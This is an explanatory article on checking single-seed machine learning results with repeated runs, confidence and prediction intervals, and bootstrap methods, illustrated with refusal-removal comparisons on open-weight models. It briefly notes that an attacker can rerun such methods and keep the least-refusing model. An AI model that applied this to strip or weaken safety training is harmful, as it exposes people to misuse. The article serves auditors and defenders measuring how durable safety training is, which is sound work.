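# Checking single-seed results in machine learning with repeated runs and bootstrap confidence intervals

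## What one run can and cannot show

Machine learning researchers usually support a new method with a table that ranks several methods by how well their models score on the same test. Many steps in this process involve chance. A pseudo-random generator supplies the random choices, and its starting number, called the seed, determines them. A run is one complete execution of a method, from its random start to its final score. Many papers report one run per method, so each score in the table depends partly on the method and partly on the seed. Researchers can separate these effects by repeating each method with different seeds (a seed sweep) and putting an interval around each result. They often compute the interval with the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data with replacement.

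Such tables matter for the safety of language models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. The refusal rate is the share of test prompts that a model refuses to answer, as labelled by a judge. The judge can be a person, a keyword rule or another model, and all of these make mistakes. A refusal-removal method is any change to a model meant to stop it refusing harmful requests.

Defenders and auditors compare these methods to learn how durable a model's safety training is. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say that safety training is the only protection that still applies after release, so the remaining risk depends largely on whether that training survives further changes. They add that the usual evaluations can overstate how durable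 safeguards are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern, because released weights spread irreversibly and their safeguards are relatively easy to remove. Most developers of leading open-weight models publish no tests of modified versions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) names OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only such model known to have had a reported pre-release test of adversarial retraining. Auditors therefore rely on comparisons by outside researchers, and it matters whether repeating those comparisons would give the same results.

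### What a seed fixes

A neural network is a large collection of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts in many small steps. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a comparison of agents that learn to act in simulated grid worlds, the training seed sets the initial weights, the order in which the agent sees its training maps, and the random draws used to choose its actions during training. When researchers fine-tune an existing model (train it further on new data), most of the weights already have values, so the seed determines less, but it still sets the order of the data and the starting values of any weights the method adds. Each adjustment starts from the weights left by the previous one, so an early difference carries into every later step, and two runs of one method with different seeds end with different models.

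In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) measured how much each source of randomness contributes to the variation between runs. They trained an image generator 25 times with different seeds and scored it by Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones (lower is better). The scores averaged 34.7 and typically differed from that average by 0.44. The spread was 0.34 when only the noise added at each training step varied, 0.29 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.22 when only the data order varied. As a control, they repeated the training with all three fixed. The weights still came out different, because processors working in parallel do not always add numbers in the same order, but the spread of scores fell to 0.05. For this family of models, nearly all of the variation therefore came from the seeded draws rather than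 the hardware.

### A model and the method that made it

A single run is good evidence about the model it produced. If that model refuses 20% of a long list of prompts, it will probably refuse about 20% of similar ones. But a claim about the method covers every model that the same recipe could have produced with other seeds.

The standard example of relying on one run is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Thousands of papers have described its abilities, and most of them studied the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from one training run. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 new copies with different initial weights and data orders to check how typical that checkpoint was. Retraining took a lot of compute, about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips for each copy.

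The original model fell within the range of the new copies on most tests. It beat all 25 at recognising duplicate questions but did worse than they did at answering questions about a passage. On one version of that test, the copies led by 1.9 to 2.9 percentage points. Sellam and colleagues say the original "appears to be an outlier". The seed is only one possible reason, because they could not reproduce the original recipe exactly. They used a newer collection of the text and longer passages throughout, and trained for two million steps instead of one million. At one million steps, their copies matched the original on the passage questions but lagged on a broader set of language tests. With only one original run, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the recipe and how much from the seed.

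Choosing the best of several runs can widen the gap between a reported model's score and what its method usually achieves. *BERT* (2018), which introduced the model of that name, reports that fine-tuning the larger version was sometimes unstable on small datasets. It used several restarts and kept the model that did best on a development set, which is data held back for such choices. This is a sensible way to get a good model, but the score is from the best of several attempts, so someone who fine-tunes the model once should expect a lower one.

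How much runs differ also depends on the measure. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the main test, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On a harder set, in which the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first ("the doctor visited the lawyer", "the lawyer visited the doctor"), scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Sellam and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test of pronoun resolution. Accuracy barely changed between seeds, while a correlation measuring gender bias ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

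Other results vary less between runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports ten training runs at each of five model sizes, with average accuracy largely consistent across seeds. An outlier check flagged two of the fifty runs, both among the ten at the largest size. Even among the remaining runs, models with similar averages often disagreed on individual questions, with agreement of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A steady accuracy score is therefore weak grounds for assuming a steady refusal rate, which has to be measured over several runs.

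### Putting numbers on the spread

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. For several weeks, they read small differences in accuracy as signs of a problem with the training data, and they built five more datasets in response. They then retrained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. Every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than the 7.7 pp gap between the best and worst of these three runs.

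Their scores are enough to illustrate the basic measures, which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) explains for beginners. The mean is 73.8%. The standard deviation is the typical distance of a single run from the mean. It is calculated by squaring each score's distance from the mean (2.4, 5.1 and 2.6 pp), adding the squares, dividing by the number of runs minus one, and taking the square root, which gives 4.4 pp. With a single run, the divisor is zero and the standard deviation is undefined, because one run contains no information about how much runs differ.

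The standard error is the typical error of an estimate, here the mean. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so 4.4/√3, or about 2.5 pp. More runs shrink the standard error. They also give a better estimate of the standard deviation, but they don't shrink it, because it is a property of the method.

A confidence interval is a range computed by a method whose ranges contain the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. For a mean over many runs, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. With few runs, the standard deviation is only a rough estimate, so a larger multiplier is taken from Student's t distribution, 2.26 for ten runs and 4.30 for three. The interval for the Greek scores is 73.8 ± 10.9, or roughly 63% to 85%. Even this wide range depends on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve, which is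 doubtful when two runs score about the same and one scores far lower.

Coverage is a property of a procedure, defined as the share of repetitions in which the procedure's interval contains the true value. Any particular interval either contains the true value or misses it, and the researcher cannot tell which. A procedure labeled 95% may have lower coverage in practice because its assumptions fail or because the interval estimates a different quantity from the one the reader has in mind, as often happens in single-run tables.

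### Two layers of uncertainty

Each score in a table of refusal rates depends on the seed, which determined the model the method produced, and on the test prompts, which were chosen from all those that might have been used. Error bars in published tables usually cover only the choice of prompts. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated the error from their choice of 1,000 questions at ±3.4 percentage points, and found that variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

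More prompts cannot make up for missing runs. Suppose a seed happens to give a model that refuses 3 percentage points more often than the method's average. A longer list of prompts measures that model's refusal rate more precisely, but it doesn't remove the excess. Comparing the prompts with one another cannot reveal the excess either, because it shifts the whole list and the comparison only shows how much the prompts differ in difficulty.

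The same point can be put as a formula. *Memory or a Clock?* splits the variance of a score (the square of its standard deviation) into four parts, which carry over from maps to prompts:

- σ²ᵣᵤₙ, real differences between runs
- σ²ₚᵣₒₘₚₜ, differences in difficulty that all runs share
- σ²ₘᵢₓ, the tendency of particular runs to find particular prompts easier or harder
- σ²ₙₒᵢₛₑ, variation when the same model meets the same prompt again

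With S runs, m prompts and r responses to each prompt, the variance of a method's mean score is

σ²ᵣᵤₙ/S + σ²ₚᵣₒₘₚₜ/m + σ²ₘᵢₓ/(S·m) + σ²ₙₒᵢₛₑ/(S·m·r).

Only S appears beneath the run term. When S is 1, that term stays at full size however large m and r become.

In a hypothetical example, a method produces models that refuse 20% of prompts on average, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A researcher trains one model, tests it, and computes the usual 95% confidence interval for its refusal rate from the prompts.

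| Prompts | Standard error from prompts | Total standard deviation around the method's mean | Coverage of the method's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 pp | 5.0 pp | 88% |
| 400 | 2.0 pp | 3.6 pp | 72% |
| 2,500 | 0.8 pp | 3.1 pp | 39% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 pp | 3.0 pp | 20% |

As the test set grows, the score from one run becomes a somewhat better estimate of the method's mean, but the confidence interval becomes much less likely to contain that mean. This is because the interval narrows around the score of the one model tested, which may be several points away from the method's mean. The interval's coverage of that model's own true score stays near 95% at every test set size.

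Krishnamachari uses the statistical term pseudoreplication for the mistake of treating many measurements from one run as independent experiments. In Krishnamachari's example, a simulation records a million data packets in one run, so the researcher has one experimental unit observed a million times. Dufour and colleagues make the same point about image generators: ten times as many images from one trained network would cut the sampling noise about threefold but would not change the spread between networks. In *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026), each main score comes from one training run, and the intervals come from resampling 900 test items. The paper warns that a model retrained with another seed could score outside those intervals.

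Differences between training runs can contribute less to the variation in scores than evaluation noise does. In *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026), the standard deviation of a single run's score was 0.0142 with four sampled answers per problem and 0.0107 with eight. Unlimited answers would reduce it to 0.0053, the part due to training, so more evaluation was clearly worthwhile there. Small test sets can also exaggerate the differences between runs. Across 1,000 fine-tunings of the smaller BERT, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found a standard deviation of 0.80 pp on the test set, but estimated that only 0.21 pp would remain with unlimited test data. For the larger BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 pp, so nearly all of the spread came from real differences between runs.

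Whether the choice of prompts adds uncertainty depends on the estimand, the quantity a study is trying to estimate. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) points out that the choice of test items adds sampling error only if the items stand for a wider population. If the question concerns one fixed list, there is no such error. Shared prompt difficulty also cancels when the question is which of two methods scores higher on the same list. Variation between runs remains in both cases, as does any randomness in how a model writes its answers. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that one model may refuse a prompt and then comply with it when only the text-sampling seed changes. An interval for a claim about methods in general has to allow for both runs and prompts. The Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues does this by resampling the two together.

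### How large a gap chance can produce

Two equally good methods can get different scores when each is run once. If both have the same mean score over all seeds and a run-to-run standard deviation of 3 pp, the variance of the gap between two independent scores is the sum of their variances, 3² + 3² = 18. The standard deviation of the gap is √18, or about 4.2 pp.

A gap of 5 pp is thus only about 1.2 standard deviations from zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, two methods that do not differ would show a larger gap, in either direction, in about 24% of such comparisons. They would show a gap above 8.3 pp in only 5%. These figures include only the variation between runs, and a short prompt list would add more.

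Single runs can also rank two methods in the wrong order. If one method is truly better by 3 percentage points, the worse one still scores higher in about 24% of single-run comparisons.

These figures depend heavily on the run-to-run standard deviation of 3 pp. If it were 1 pp, equal methods would differ by more than 5 pp in about 4 of 10,000 comparisons. At 2 pp this would happen in 8% of comparisons, and at the 4.4 pp of the Greek experiment in about 42%, though the bell curve is a poor fit for a method that occasionally fails outright. Judging a 5 pp gap therefore requires an estimate of the run-to-run standard deviation, which a table with one run per method does not provide.

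## Checking a published single-run table

To audit a single-run table, the auditor first identifies the exact claim and the number of independent runs behind each score. The auditor then works out what any "±" measures, looks for signs that someone picked the best run, and borrows or measures a standard deviation. Finally, the auditor reruns the method and compares the published score with the new ones. The steps before the reruns require only the paper, its appendix and some arithmetic.

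### The claim and the runs behind it

"Method A beats method B" may be a claim about the two models the researchers trained or about the methods' average scores over seeds. To judge how durable a model's safety training is, someone comparing refusal-removal methods needs the averages, because whoever applies a method later will start from a different seed. The auditor writes down which claim the paper makes, on which measure and by what margin.

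The next step is to count the runs. A repeat counts as a separate run only if the researchers restarted the process that the claim is about, and many apparent repeats don't qualify. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) collects the evaluation settings of 21 language models trained to reason. Where the settings were known, scores on one mathematics test used between 1 and 64 sampled answers per problem. Even 64 answers come from one trained model, so they count as one run for a claim about the training method.

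A seed sweep can also cover only part of the randomness. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) describes a method that adapts a model by optimising an image in its input. Every run began from the same image, and the seed changed only the prompt order and which answers were sampled during training. The spread over those seeds therefore excludes any variation from changing the starting image.

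### What the "±" measures

The three scores from the Greek experiment average 73.8%. A paper could print this as 73.8 ± 4.4 (the standard deviation), ± 2.5 (the standard error) or ± 10.9 (the 95% confidence interval). It could also print ± 3.4, which reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. A reader who mistakes one of these for another can be wrong about the uncertainty by a factor of four.

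*What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) includes one conference's checklist guidelines, under which authors should state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, how they calculated it, and which source of variation it covers. If a table's caption omits these details, the completed checklist, usually at the end of the paper, is a good place to look for them.

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated small reasoning models, including nine that other groups had trained from one base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, with reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). The original papers had used different software, prompts and sampling settings. The re-evaluation used one standard set-up for all the models and repeated each evaluation with ten seeds on the smaller tests, including AIME'24 and AIME'25, two years of a school mathematics competition.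 AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 percentage points.

Their "±" is the standard deviation over the ten evaluation seeds. The gaps in standard errors below follow from their figures.

| Model | AIME'24 | Lead over base, in standard errors | AIME'25 | Lead over base, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | – | 22.3 ± 5.2 | – |
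| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 0.9 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 0.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 2.6 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 0.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 3.7 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 2.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 3.2 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 3.7 |

The Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests. In the re-evaluation, the three models averaged between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME'24, which is hard to distinguish from the base model's score. Many of the other reported gains also fell within the range of scores the base model produced when only the evaluation seed changed. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that only DeepScaleR, of the nine models, had robust, significant gains across the tests.

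The standard deviation describes how much a score from one evaluation varies. An average over ten evaluations varies less, and its spread is the standard error, which for the base model on AIME'24 is 4.8/√10, or 1.5 pp. Sampling luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain STILL-3's 6.0 pp lead on AIME'24. But the lead fell to 1.7 pp on the following year's problems, so it may have been specific to the 30 problems in AIME'24. Hochlehnert and colleagues found the same drop in other models trained with reinforcement learning and interpreted it as overfitting.

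None of these seeds involved retraining, so even DeepScaleR's lead is a finding about one trained model and not about its recipe.

### Signs of a selected run

As with BERT's restarts, the best of several runs usually scores above the method's average. A single run has an even chance of beating the mean of a bell curve. The best of five beats it unless all five fall below, which happens once in 32 times. The average size of the lead is

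∫ z · 5φ(z)Φ(z)⁴ dz ≈ 1.16 standard deviations,

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the share of runs below z. The factor 5 is there because any of the five runs could be the best, and Φ(z)⁴ is the chance that the other four score lower. The lead keeps growing with the number of attempts, but slowly.

| Runs tried | Average lead of the best run | Lead if the standard deviation is 3 pp |
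|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations | 1.7 pp |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.5 pp |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 pp |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 pp |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 pp |

Measurements on real datasets fit this pattern. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 benchmark datasets, found that reporting the best of 10 seeds raised AUC (0.5 for random guessing, 1 for a perfect score) by 0.016 on average, and reporting the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. The second increase is 1.6 times the first, the same ratio as between the last two rows above. The inflation shrank as the datasets grew, because the seeds in that study differed only through measurement noise. If different seeds produce models that really differ, as they did for the larger BERT, more test data will not remove the inflation.

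Selection also makes significance tests misleading. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) considers a reporter who has results on N datasets and publishes only the most favourable one. If the method has no effect and the test has a false-alarm rate of α, the chance that at least one result is "significant" is 1 − (1 − α)^N. With α at 5%, that is 23% for five datasets and 40% for ten. The same formula applies to independent seeds.

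Giving every method the same number of tries only partly solves the problem. If two methods both average 62 but have standard deviations of 3 and 1, the best of five runs will average about 65.5 for the first and 63.2 for the second, so the more erratic method looks better. An auditor should look for the number of tries each method got, and for words such as "best", "top" or "restarts". The notes on statistical significance are also worth reading. For example, *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) discloses in its checklist that one of its tables gives each method's best result across three seeds as well as the average, so a reader can use the average.

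The practice has a long history in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks learn to act by trial and error. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) noted that several well-known codebases contained routines that searched for the best seed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) listed the number of trials behind results in seven papers. Five reported three to nine trials, and the other two had averaged only their top runs. In the study's best-known experiment, the researchers ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and got learning curves that differed significantly on a standard test (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). These figures are rough because they average the test over all of training, but the gap between the curves came from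 seeds alone.

Selection can occur without anyone intending it. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) tested 10,000 seeds for an image classifier and found a gap of almost 2 pp between the best and worst accuracy. If the scores follow a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of only about 0.25 pp. The paper still argues that many published results are overstated, because researchers keep the variants that happened to score well and reviewers prefer papers with higher scores. A published single-run score may therefore be above the method's average even if it was reported honestly.

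Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, traced this effect in their own work. Their system, which came third in a competition, picks the one true statement out of three about an image. They made ten submissions, and the leaderboard kept the best, a model fine-tuned on 2,600 examples. All of their trained submissions used the same seed, and the error rate on the 1,000 test items fell from 4.9% with 2,000 training examples to 3.9% with 2,348 and 3.5% with 2,600, which looked like a benefit from more data.

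They then retrained the system at all four training sizes with three new seeds each. The average error rates were 4.0%, 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.1%, from the smallest training set to the largest, so the apparent benefit disappeared. The winning score was the lowest of sixteen runs. With a mean near 4.05% and a standard deviation of about 0.3 pp, the lowest of sixteen would average 3.5%, so chance accounts for all of that score's advantage over the other runs.

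A bootstrap over the test items gave the original improvement from 2,000 to 2,348 examples a 95% interval of 0.1 to 2.0 pp, which excludes zero. But that interval covered only the choice of items, and the improvement disappeared with new seeds. A larger claim in the same paper did hold up. The best system without fine-tuning had an error rate of 6.2%, far above the average of the retrained models at every size.

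### A standard deviation to compare against

Before rerunning anything, an auditor can calculate how small the run-to-run standard deviation would have to be for chance alone to rarely produce a published gap. Single runs of two equally good methods differ by more than 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, standard deviations only 5% of the time. A gap of 5 pp is therefore this rare only if the standard deviation is below 1.8 pp. The auditor can then check whether any comparable experiment supports a figure that low.

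A spread borrowed from other experiments has to come from a closely matching setup, because it depends on the method, the task and the amount of data. In *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART*, three seeds on four question-answering tasks gave standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.6 pp for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, and 1.7 to 3.1 pp for the image-based method. On a fifth task, the image-based method's development scores ended at 69.8%, 87.0% and 78.6%, a standard deviation of 8.6 pp, so an estimate borrowed from the first four tasks would have been far too low.

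The amount of training data also matters, but unpredictably. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared two sources of variation in measures of how evenly a speech model performs across groups of speakers: the training seed and the degree of compression. The seed was the larger source in 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours of training speech, but in only 6 with 960 hours. Nobody could have extrapolated this decline from the smaller experiments, because the spread between seeds grew by a factor of 1.37 between 100 and 460 hours.

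A standard deviation measured from a few runs is also uncertain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 pp for their 4.4 pp, assuming a normal distribution. They warn that applying their figure to other models is an assumption. It makes sense to compare the published gap with both a low and a high value for the standard deviation. If the gap is large compared with both, reruns are less urgent. If the conclusion depends on which value is used, only reruns of the methods in question will settle it.

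### Rerunning the method

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) reran their own comparison of two self-improvement methods, and the conclusion reversed. In self-improvement, a language model trains on answers it wrote itself. With the majority-vote method, the model answers each problem eight times and trains on the answers that agree with the most common result. With the other method, STaR, it trains only on answers that match the known solution. Both methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and trained it for three rounds. The researchers sampled 128 answers to each test problem to measure accuracy precisely.

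With the first seed, majority-vote training raised accuracy on a set of 175 problems by 4.0 percentage points, and STaR raised it by 5.6. Majority-vote training also seemed to do less damage, with 0.55 problems lost for each one gained, compared with 0.70 for STaR. Xu and colleagues then ran both methods with two more seeds and scored the results on the same problems. STaR raised accuracy by 5.6 and 6.9 points. Majority-vote training lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points, and its losses rose to 1.53 and 1.33 problems for each one gained.

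Over the three seeds, majority-vote training changed accuracy by an average of +0.1 pp, with a standard deviation of 3.5 pp. The 95% confidence interval for the mean extends almost 9 pp to each side, so the method could still be useful, but its first result did not predict the next two. The same was true on competition problems, where the changes were +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 pp.

A bootstrap over problems would have understated how much the results vary between runs, because it only accounts for the choice of problems. For the first majority-vote run, on a larger set of 1,163 problems, the bootstrap interval for the ratio of losses to gains was 0.46 to 0.79. The ratios for both later seeds were far outside that interval, and the spread over the three seeds was about three times as wide.

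A rerun is informative only if nothing but the seed has changed, which is hard to arrange. In *GateTruth*, Bhadra (2026) tested seven language models on designing computer hardware and found that three had hit a limit on output length, leaving up to 22 of 60 tasks without usable code. Eight days later, Bhadra repeated the test with a limit four times as high. One model's score rose from 28 to 43, moving it from fifth place to first. The higher limit plausibly caused the change in ranking, but the rerun doesn't isolate its effect, because the hosted models may have changed under the same names, the scoring software was a different build, and Bhadra had improved the program that reads the answers.

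Hardware and software can change scores even when the settings look identical. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and saw scores on AIME'24 differ by up to 8 percentage points. They also compared two evaluation programs, averaging over three seeds. One model scored 26.6% with both programs. Another scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other, though with so few seeds on 30 problems, that gap could be due to chance. An auditor should therefore reuse the original code, prompts, sampling settings and scoring rules where available, and rerun the rival method under the same conditions.

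### Judging the rerun

Suppose a paper reports a score of 70 from one run of its method. An auditor reruns the method with five new seeds and gets 61, 64, 58, 66 and 61. The mean is 62 and the standard deviation is 3.1.

The 95% confidence interval for the method's mean is 62 ± 2.78 × 3.1/√5, or about 58 to 66. The published 70 lies outside it, but that doesn't show the paper is wrong, because the interval is for the average over many runs and the 70 comes from one run. Individual runs vary much more than averages do.

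The right tool is a prediction interval, a range built to contain the next single run in a stated share of repetitions. For n reruns with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, it is

x̄ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n).

The 1 under the root accounts for the new run's variation, and the 1/n accounts for the uncertainty in the mean. The multiplier t, again from Student's t distribution, is 2.78 for five reruns. The interval is 62 ± 2.78 × 3.1 × 1.095, or about 53 to 71. Like the t-based confidence interval, it assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

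A published score of 70 falls just inside the range expected for a single run. It could be an honest report of one lucky run, so the auditor has no grounds to allege an error or misconduct. But it overstates the method's average performance by about 8 points. Given the confidence interval for the mean, the overstatement could be between about 4 and 12 points.

Compatibility is a weak finding when there are few reruns. With three reruns, the prediction interval extends about five standard deviations to each side, and with five it extends about three, so almost any published score would pass. With ten, it extends 2.4. A later section covers how to choose the number of reruns. A score outside the interval does not prove misconduct. The authors may have reported the best of many runs, or the rerun may differ from the original in some setting that neither paper mentions. The auditor's next step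 is to ask the authors how many runs they made and to compare the two set-ups line by line.

Checking the ranking in the original table requires rerunning both methods being compared. If the paper reported 70 for its method and 65 for a rival, the rerun mean of 62 removes the evidence that the paper's method has the higher average. It does not show that the rival's average is higher, because the 65 also comes from a single run and may be just as inflated by luck.

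### When one run is enough

Some researchers object that repeating runs is excessive for large effects, and some published results support them. Xu and colleagues found that training on the answers of a much larger model raised accuracy on competition problems by 13.0, 14.7 and 15.8 pp across three seeds. Any one of those runs would have led to the right conclusion. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that none of 1,000 reasoning traces from their base model were in Greek, while about 98% were after fine-tuning. That share stayed the same across three seeds, even though accuracy varied by 7.7 pp.

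*The learner who does not learn* (2026) makes this argument about its own results. The researchers trained language-model tutors once per condition without fixing the seed. The tutoring collapsed in 100% of test cases at every size of added weights they tried, and again in all 200 new cases. The new cases are evidence only about the models already trained. The agreement across sizes is stronger evidence because each size was a separate training run, and so a repeat of a kind. The researchers accept that they cannot interpret small differences between the sizes.

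A large gap is convincing only if it is also large relative to the run-to-run spread on the same measure, including the chance that a run fails outright. When McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times, scores on one of their tests ranged from 0% to 66%, so a gap of 50 percentage points between two single runs could have been due to chance. A huge lead over a method that scored near zero is especially suspect, because that method's only run may have failed.

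*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, accepts single-seed results for measurements that researchers can bound from within one trial, such as a speedup timed over repeated batches. It rejects them for a 2 pp gain in accuracy from training, where variation between seeds dominates. This distinction is useful, but the guide also treats stable results across prompts and settings within a trial as evidence that another seed would give much the same result. That inference holds only when the seed has little influence on the quantity, because measurements within one run can't reveal a shift that affects the whole trained model.

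The other objection is cost. It is decisive for the largest models, because their developers cannot train them from scratch five times to obtain a standard deviation. It is much weaker for fine-tuning, and most comparisons of refusal-removal methods are closer to fine-tuning than to training from scratch. Xu and colleagues spent about $280 of their roughly $3,200 total on the four extra runs that reversed their conclusion. Hoque and Hossain did their twelve retrainings with a recipe that fits on two older GPUs. But small effects require more seeds, so even moderate costs add up, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos could not afford as many seeds as their small effects required.

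When reruns aren't possible, the claims must be limited to what a single run can support. *GLOBE* (2025), which introduces a neural network for physical simulations, does this for its main benchmark. Repeating every condition would have taken more compute than was available, so the paper labels its results as single-run estimates and draws no conclusions from small differences. Researchers who can't repeat the training can still report how one trained model performed, and they can repeat its evaluation, which takes little compute. They can also rerun the method on a smaller model, although the speech experiments show that the spread of results can change greatly with the scale of training.

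## Designing a seed sweep

Before repeating runs, researchers have to decide what they want to estimate. That choice determines which sources of randomness to vary and how to compare the results.

### Choosing the estimand

A seed sweep is usually used to estimate a method's mean score over all seeds. It can also estimate the probability that one run of method A beats one run of method B, written P(A > B). Researchers may also care about bad outcomes, such as the lowest score in ten new runs or the share of runs that fail outright.

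These estimands can rank methods differently. Suppose method A scores 80 in nine runs out of ten and 0 in the other, while method B always scores 75. B has the higher mean (75 against 72) and the better worst case, but A beats B in 90% of comparisons. For a developer testing safety training, the worst case matters because an attacker can rerun a refusal-removal method with new seeds and keep the model that refuses least. A worst-case estimand needs a fixed number of runs, since the lowest refusal rate in fifty runs will usually be below the lowest in five.

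*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) proposes calling method A better than method B if the confidence interval for P(A > B) lies entirely above 0.5 and extends past 0.75. If both methods' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, then P(A > B) = Φ(Δ/(σ√2)), where Δ is the difference between the means, so 0.75 corresponds to a difference in means of about 0.95σ.

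They tested the rule in simulations based on five real tasks, counting any case with P(A > B) above 0.75 as a real improvement. Comparing single runs with a required gap of about 2σ gave about 10% false alarms and missed about 75% of real improvements. Averaging 50 runs per method cut false alarms below 5% but missed about 90% of real improvements, because the required gap was twice the smallest lead that counted as an improvement and averaging removed the lucky runs that had sometimes cleared it. The rule based on P(A > B) gave about 5% false alarms and missed about 30% of real improvements.

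### Deciding what to vary

A sweep should vary whatever would differ for the next person who applies the method, and hold constant whatever the claim names.

| Source of randomness | What differs between runs | Vary it if the claim covers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | The seed of the original training | Models in general, not one released model |
| Initial weights | Starting values, including those of any weights the method adds | The training method |
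| Data order | The sequence of training examples | The training method |
| Choice of examples | Which examples come from a larger pool | Other datasets of the same kind |
| Hyperparameter search | The settings that the search selects | The whole procedure, including tuning |
| Text sampling | The words a model draws when it answers | A model's typical behaviour |
| Hardware and batching | Rounding errors | Results on other machines |

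Bouthillier and colleagues measured several of these sources on five tasks: two with images, two with text and one in biology. They changed one source at a time, with 200 seeds for each. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the data order. They also ran several methods of searching for hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) 20 times each. On average, the searches caused as much variance as the initial weights.

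A simple model of test-set error predicted the variance from resampling the data well, so most of that variance seems to have come from the limited number of test examples. A sweep that scores every run on one fixed prompt list would not show this variance.

Later measurements on language models differ, with the seed usually affecting scores more than the sample of test data. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (Yuan and Zobel, 2025) reports results for nine kinds of model trained on text classification and question answering, with 100 seeds each. Resampling the test set moved the F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, by a standard deviation of about 0.015 or less in most cases. Changing the seed moved it by more than 0.075 in 9 of 11 cases with neural language models. Yuan and Zobel did not tune the settings, which may have made training less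 stable.

Other recent studies found that several sources of variation matter. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and substantial differences even when the data order stayed the same. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), redrawing a random selection of documents gave standard deviations of up to 0.56 percentage points, similar to those from changing the training seed. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) found that text sampling alone moved the scores of fixed models by 0.2 to 1.2 points, compared with 0.3 points across three training runs. No ranking of these sources holds everywhere, so a small pilot is a better guide than another study's ranking.

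The starting model is an easily overlooked source of variation. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small models on synthetic statements about the positions of cities, then fine-tuned each one to compute angles between pairs of cities. The models ended their original training with almost equal losses (a measure of prediction error), but their accuracy on questions that mixed two regions ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the models fourteen times each. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the original training seed, except in models with middling scores.

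If real language models behave the same way, a sweep that fine-tunes one released model may find a tiny standard deviation and miss most of the variation between starting models. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) states that one set of its seed statistics depends on a shared starting model and does not measure the variation of the full process. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026) measures two spreads, one across three fine-tunings of one trained model and the other across three original training runs, each fine-tuned once. The second spread therefore includes variation from both the original training and the fine-tuning.

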